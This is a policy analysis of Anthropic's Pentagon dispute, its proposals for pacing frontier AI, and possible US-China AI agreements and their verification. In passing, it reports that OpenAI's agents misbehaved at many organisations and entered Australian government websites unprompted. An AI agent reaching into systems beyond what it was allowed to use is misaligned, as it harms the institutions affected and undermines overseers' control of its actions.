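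By 20 November the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If both current rulings stand, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Contractors could still use Claude for other customers, as could other agencies. Some government agencies, including the NSA, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April while the lawsuits continued.

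#### What the dispute means for the strategy

The dispute doesn't prove that the department wanted to spy on Americans or let machines decide whom to kill. But the department promised only to act lawfully, so "all lawful uses" gives people no more protection than the law does. American law still lets agencies buy large amounts of personal data. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, filed a brief on how much data the department and other agencies already collect and on the dangers of analysing it with AI.

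Congress could address much of what concerns both sides by passing Amodei's safeguards. The department could then use AI for every lawful purpose, and elected representatives would have set the limits. Congress could also enforce those limits better than a company can. Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude, so it might never have known if officials had broken the contract.

Congress might find it hard to persuade the military to accept a shutdown switch. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to stop when a court or another lawful authority orders it, while Hegseth has argued that AI that shuts down unexpectedly could make operations fail. A good design could reduce the conflict, for example by letting a court disable weapons inside the United States but not at the front, though an enemy would still try to hack the switch.

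Anthropic's limit on surveillance also protected only Americans. Its terms allowed some intelligence collection abroad, and American privacy law gives foreigners much less protection than citizens. German and Japanese voters might ask why their countries should join a coalition whose leading member could use AI to read their messages. Under the plan to share intelligence, a government barred from spying on its own citizens could also ask an ally to do it. Amodei's principles do not address this, although the coalition could forbid such exchanges.

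### Who would decide whether a member still qualifies

The Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) in Sweden, which rates countries using thousands of experts' judgements, downgraded the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy in its 2026 report. This means that elections are still free but courts and the legislature restrain the government less. Freedom House's score for the United States had already fallen from 94 out of 100 in 2010 to 84 in 2024. V-Dem has called India an "electoral autocracy" since 2021, and downgraded Israel to an electoral democracy in its report covering 2023.

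These ratings depend heavily on judgement. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline. India's government has rejected its ratings as misleading. A coalition that expelled members for low scores would soon face disputes over who had calculated them.

A coalition meant to last for decades would probably need a way to remove members, because some could become authoritarian in that time. As an invented example, if the coalition had 20 members and each had an independent 1% chance a year of becoming authoritarian, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years is 87%, though the chance for any particular member is only about 10%.

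In June 2026 Amodei made safeguards against AI-powered repression a condition of membership, but he did not say who would check them. The European Union's experience suggests that members may be poor judges of one another. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights for violating democratic values, but only after all the other governments agree that the violation is serious and persistent. When it began proceedings against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, the two governments promised to protect each other, and neither lost its vote. The EU had more success withholding money from Hungary, a step that did not require unanimity.

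A coalition could guard against misuse by letting a majority of members suspend a country's supply of new chips, on the advice of independent inspectors. That might work against a small member, but it would be hardest to use against the United States, the member that could do the most harm. The United States designs most of the chips and has most of the computing power. The Netherlands could stop selling chipmaking machines and Taiwan could stop making Nvidia's processors, but both rely on American military protection.

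The risk of decline is not a reason for democracies to let China lead, because even a weakened democracy usually has opposition parties, independent newspapers and judges who rule against the government, as Lin did. But the risk does make the order of events important, because a government that gets the tools of repression before the safeguards can use those tools to prevent the safeguards.

### What Anthropic stands to gain

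Amodei runs a company that would profit from much of what he proposes. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, is among the many critics of the strategy who point to this conflict of interest. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes a broader objection, summed up in its title. If a company presents its product as a weapon in a national contest, it can ask for protection from foreign competitors, and its opponents may look as though they are helping the enemy.

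The reply is that Anthropic has also asked for binding regulation of itself. It supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI companies to be more open about safety. In June 2026 it went further and proposed mandatory testing of the most powerful models, which Amodei compares to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. He also says that AI companies need more checks on their power than ordinary businesses do, citing the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state.

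Asking for regulation is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks, because large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller ones. The compute threshold in Anthropic's proposal would reduce this problem by exempting most start-ups. But a new competitor at the frontier would still have to pay for tests that Anthropic already had the staff to handle.

It is easier to judge the company's motives by looking at what each proposal would do to its business.

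| Proposal | Likely effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Deny advanced chips to China | Weaker competitors, and perhaps more chips for American buyers |
| Punish companies that copy American models through distillation | Better protection for its main product |
| Promote exports of American AI | More customers |
| Require outside tests and let the government block unsafe models | Higher costs and possible delays, shared with its rivals |
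| Limit autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance | Less government business for companies willing to do this work, which Anthropic has refused |

The dispute with the Department of War is the best evidence that Anthropic's commitments are more than marketing. The company estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone, and it could have avoided them by dropping two sentences from a contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google, who had no obvious commercial reason to help a competitor, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But a public stand on principle may attract customers and staff, and the government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began.

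Chip controls could be wise policy even if they make Amodei richer, so none of this settles whether the strategy is good. The more practical danger is that the US government will adopt only the profitable half. By late 2026 it had restricted chip sales to China, though not consistently, and set up a programme to promote American AI abroad. It had passed none of the four safeguards, and had tried to punish the company that proposed them for insisting on two similar limits.

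## Whether a lead helps or hinders an agreement with China

Democracies could slow AI development on their own only while their lead over China lasted. A longer slowdown needs China's agreement, and people who want a longer slowdown disagree about whether the American lead makes that agreement easier to get.

Anthropic thinks a large American lead helps the chances of an agreement, because it gives Washington more to bargain with. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, reply that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A deal that only froze both countries' AI at current levels would do that.

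Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a conversation in Beijing that suggests some people there see the danger. The American columnist mentioned that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The reply was, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark doesn't establish China's policy, but anyone who thinks this way will suspect that China would still lose under an agreement, only more slowly.

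Both sides can cite examples from the Cold War. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to put nuclear weapons under an international authority once inspections had begun. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. In 1963 the Americans had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviets, yet the two countries agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. That treaty let both keep building weapons. They did not limit their missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. So a large lead doesn't rule out an agreement, but it may rule out one that freezes the balance of power.

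### The three steps of September 2026

The first of Amodei's three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* would place outside evaluators, from a group such as the nonprofit METR, inside each frontier company. They would check the company's safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He points to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, as a precedent.

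Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government behind them can punish the bank, and that evaluators invited in by an AI company have no such power. This is a good objection to relying on evaluators alone. Evaluators could still discover that a company had broken a promise, which is the part of their job that matters most for an agreement with another country.

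The second step, an agreement among companies in democracies on standards and limits, would need some government help, because competitors who jointly hold back a product may break antitrust law.

In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that any slowdown before then must be "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). Otherwise, he thinks, Chinese projects would pull ahead, run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps let China dominate democracies militarily. To protect the lead, he wants the chip controls and curbs on distillation that Anthropic had already proposed, and better security at AI companies.

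Amodei expected little from the talks with China. In a CBS interview after the essay came out, he said he thought the only treaty China and the United States could probably sign was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China care less about losing control of AI. But Amodei's condition doesn't really depend on that claim, because a careful Chinese company could also overtake an American one that had slowed down too much.

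### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose American companies, at full speed, are 12 months from a dangerous level of capability, and China is seven months behind them, its average lag since 2023. China would then reach that level in 19 months. American companies could delay by at most seven months in total before China got there first. The table shows how this limit changes with the size of the lead and the speed at which China advances.

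| American lead | Speed of Chinese progress | China reaches the dangerous level in | Most extra time for American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Full | 19 months | 7 months |
| 18 months | Full | 30 months | 18 months |
| 7 months | Half | 38 months | 26 months |
| 7 months | A quarter | 76 months | 64 months |

Slowing China to half speed provides more time than extending the lead to 18 months, and enough for the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and getting that much time would almost certainly require China's cooperation.

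### The November plan and Anthropic's own delay

In the second essay, Amodei turned the first two steps into an outline for American legislation, with five elements:

- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders test the models and audit the companies;
- evaluators work inside the companies;
- a speed limit stops AI from improving itself without pause;
- the government can slow or block training that is too risky.

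Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. American states could pass stricter laws of their own, and a company that obeyed the rules could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports both points.

Amodei's position on China hardly changed. He wants the United States to coordinate with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He backs three bills, two of which, MATCH and AI OVERWATCH, he had already listed in June. The third, on chip security, would require a way to confirm the location of exported AI chips.

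Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the 14-day wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants in law, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests investors did not think the company had given up much.

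The training delay hadn't gained much time either. In Lifland's response, the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors haven't stopped. Amodei considers a year the minimum that would help, and the estimated delay is less than 1% of that.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. The United States would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing the race, and try to slow China down too.

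Amodei would protect the lead and negotiate from it, while Lifland would give up part of it to get negotiations started. Beijing might find a real pause credible because it would set the United States back. But the pause would have to end within months if China did not respond, and the United States would then have a smaller lead to bargain with.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

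*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the US can. Pacing here means doing frontier research below full speed, for example by capping the compute that companies use for it, while they continue to sell and use AI. This would risk a research lead of a few months, but the US advantage in compute, which Parrack puts at about nine to one, is more valuable.

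Parrack estimates that a ninefold American lead in compute might let a leading American company do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, if both had equally good AI to help them. The speedup is smaller than the lead partly because several companies share the compute, so the leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its counterpart. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others.

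These two figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. By that rule, the American company could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29% of its own compute (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese company, it would work about 40% faster, and its lead would still grow.

The United States could also run far more AI workers. Suppose China has one unit of compute and America has nine, and each spends half a unit on research. America would then have 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times China's 0.5. If three American companies each spent half a unit on research, America would have 7.5 units left, still 15 times as much as China.

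Parrack adds that racing wastes time. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. A slower pace would also give American companies time to improve their security, which matters because China could erase most of their lead overnight by stealing a model.

The security argument may be the best of these. If American companies could do research nearly twice as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should be growing, but it has stayed at around seven months since 2023. Chinese companies have probably been making up the difference by copying, though the speed advantage may instead be too new to show up, since it depends partly on AI doing the research. If copying is the reason, extra compute will not increase the lead unless American companies also stop the leaks.

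Parrack considers three objections to relying on compute.

The Chinese government might pool all of China's compute in one project, while American compute remains split among competing companies. But if the largest American company had a quarter of American compute, it would still have 2.25 times as much as the whole of China. By the square-root rule, that company would work about 50% faster than the Chinese project. Putting everything into one project would also leave China with no compute to run AI in its factories, offices and army.

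**Export controls might fail during the slowdown.** If China received all the chips the Commerce Department had approved by November, the ratio would fall from 9:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1. If it got all 3.4 million chips companies had asked to send, the ratio would be between 3:1 and 4:1, and the leading American company's advantage in research speed would shrink from 90% to between 15% and 25%. This is the most serious objection, because the American government decides on the licences. Congress could reduce the danger by passing the slowdown and the chip controls in the same law.

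**The United States might lose its lead by accident if it slowed down.** An American company that fell three months behind but worked 1.9 times as fast would catch up in a little over three months. That assumes it noticed at once and that the better Chinese model did not speed up Chinese research. If AI were already doing most of the research, a three-month gap could become impossible to close. Slowing down safely therefore requires good intelligence about the best models inside Chinese companies, including unreleased ones.

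Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made a similar case for safety rules earlier, based on a tenfold American advantage. Both arguments show that the United States can accept some delay, but they may also worry Beijing, because the United States has little need of an agreement if it can slow down and still pull ahead.

### Threatening restrictions to win a deal

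Goldstein and Salib would use the American advantage as a threat. Since China won't accept permanent second place, they want Washington to be ready to hold back Chinese AI development, and to drop that threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down. The most obvious way to hold China back is to restrict the American chips that Chinese companies can still buy, or rent in foreign data centres.

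An example with invented numbers shows how a threat could work. Suppose catching up is worth 10 to China, falling far behind is worth 0, and a guaranteed second place is worth 4. Without a deal, China thinks it has an even chance of catching up.

| Situation | Value of no deal to China | Value of the deal to China | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deal freezes China in second place | 5 | 4 | Refuses |
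| A threat to throttle cuts its chance of catching up to 30% | 3 | 4 | Accepts |
| The deal lets China draw nearly level | 5 | 7 | Accepts |
| China sees a 30% chance that a race ends in disaster for everyone | 3.5 | 4 | Accepts |

Throttling makes refusal less attractive, but it works only if China thinks the United States would go through with it. An administration that earns 25% of the revenue from chip sales has a reason not to restrict them. China can make its own threats, and has already used its rare earths to get chip sales resumed. The last row involves no threat. American companies have plenty of evidence about accidents, which might persuade Beijing that the race is more dangerous than it had thought.

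Goldstein and Salib's method is also stick and carrot, since it combines a threat with a reward for giving in, but the bargain differs from the one in Amodei's 2024 plan. Under that plan, adversaries would stop competing, the coalition would keep its military superiority, and the benefits would flow one way. A mutual deal would bind the United States as well, and it could not keep China in second place permanently. Goldstein and Salib's threat is also economic, which makes it less likely to start a war than a plan for military dominance.

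Amodei's current position has a problem. If the United States will keep its export controls whatever China does, China gains no chips by slowing down, so the controls are useless as a bargaining tool. Amodei might reply that China would still benefit from a safer race. That might persuade a government that already feared losing control of AI, but it would not persuade one that mainly feared the United States.

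Lifting the controls would be risky too. China could take the chips, build up its compute for a year and then leave the agreement. The United States could limit this risk by releasing chips gradually, or by renting them out in data centres where it could cut off access. The Chinese government would probably dislike renting, since it has already discouraged its companies from depending on American chips.

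### The objection that slowing down hands China the lead

Many people in Washington think any slowdown is a mistake. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who responded to the September debate by posting repeatedly on social media about winning the AI race. The best argument for this view is that an American law would certainly slow American companies, while Washington would have to guess what Chinese companies were doing. The law would also be hard to repeal quickly, and the American lead is only months long.

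On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the leading technology companies at the White House, where six AI firms signed an Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei still welcomed the accord because it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

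Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would suit itself. His charge may be a reason to distrust the plan's details, but it doesn't affect whether a slowdown would let China take the lead.

The size of the slowdown matters. If American companies produced two much stronger models a year and waited 60 to 90 days before using each one, they would spend four to six months of every year without their best models for AI research. Older models could continue the work, so the companies would lose less than four to six months of progress a year, but they could still lose a seven-month lead within a few years. The hawks have a reasonable case against a wait that long if China does nothing in return.

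These objections have almost no force against Anthropic's own delay, which loses two or three days. The administration's chip licences could do far more to help China. If all the approved chips arrived and raised China's compute by 30 to 45%, the square-root rule suggests that Chinese research would go about 14 to 20% faster, gaining China roughly two months on the United States every year. Very few had arrived by July, so the administration still has time to reconsider.

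China might also slow down if America did. *America First*, an essay on open models, argues that the tools for pacing American companies would probably also slow open models from the rest of the world. Chinese companies learn from the answers of public American models, and an unreleased model is much harder to copy. But an American company could delay its releases without slowing its research. Such a delay would help the United States keep its lead but do little to prevent a loss of control.

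### What China and the United States have agreed so far

China's official position, set out in its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, is that AI must remain under human control, which leaves room for a safety agreement. But the initiative also opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain, so it rejects the coalition and its chip controls. When the United States and China held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions.

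That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human, not an AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up for an essay prize, calls this a modest accord and treats it as a starting point for further agreements. Both sides gave up very little, since neither is known to have wanted an AI to make that decision, and the accord included no inspections.

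AI was on the agenda again when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders should discuss the risks of people using AI as a weapon and of AI running out of control. Bessent also thinks a Chinese lead would be very dangerous, which shows that an official can want the US to lead in AI and still support talks with China.

The main result came in September, when Xi visited Washington and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi said the technology must develop under human control,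 while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) says the summit had more pomp than substance and notes that Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements.

The channel could help when AI agents get into a government's websites without anyone telling them to, as OpenAI's agents did in Australia in 2026. If American agents did this to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether it was under attack, and a believable explanation from Washington could prevent a retaliation. But the channel would fail if one side didn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

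None of these agreements limits what either country can build, but they show that chip controls have not stopped China from talking about safety, as some critics feared they would. They are weak evidence for Anthropic's view that a large lead helps, because the lead was small when the governments made them and the governments conceded little.

### What an agreement could verify

Slowing AI development would need much better checks than a telephone line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while keeping today's safe AI available. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries don't trust each other.

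Large training runs are the easiest thing to check because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. The table shows what a 90-day run would take on Nvidia H100s working at 40% of their top speed, assuming each chip and its share of the cooling uses 1.4 kilowatts.

| Calculations in the run | Chips | Electricity | How hard it would be to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 450 megawatts | Very hard, since satellites can see the building, cooling equipment and power lines |
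| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 45 megawatts | Hard to hide, but it could pass for an ordinary data centre |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 4.5 megawatts | Fairly easy |

Inspectors could also count chips. Because so few factories make the best ones, governments could register each chip as it left the factory and later check where it was, as the chip security bill would require for exports. Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number smuggled into China is about four times the number needed for the largest run in the table. Anyone using smuggled chips for such a run would still have to bring them together and power them, which would be easier to notice than the smuggling.

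It is harder to tell what known chips are doing, since a data centre that serves customers by day could run thousands of AI researchers at night. This is a problem for Parrack's version of pacing, which limits research but not other uses. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution. Chips would regularly save a kind of fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check whether the fingerprints matched. This could catch a developer who lied about a large training run, but it would require chips with trustworthy recording built in and would not reveal a run on chips that inspectors didn't know about.

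Embedded evaluators could see much more, including the code, the experiments and the plans for the next model. Within the United States, they could tell research from ordinary use. But neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's experts work inside its best AI company, because those experts could learn what a spy would want to know.

Arms control has dealt with a similar difficulty, that of checking compliance without exposing secrets. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years living outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same outside an American one in Utah. They checked what left the factories without learning how to build it. Inspectors at a data centre could likewise measure its electricity use and the traffic between its chips without reading any code.

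They would miss a better training method, because a researcher can write one on a sheet of paper. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to train an equally good language model falls by about two thirds each year. If that continues, in just over four years a run of 10²⁵ calculations could produce a model as good as one that needs 10²⁷ today, using 3,250 chips instead of 325,000. To keep capabilities from rising, an agreement would have to lower its limit on training compute by about two thirds every year, and eventually the runs it banned would be small enough to hide.
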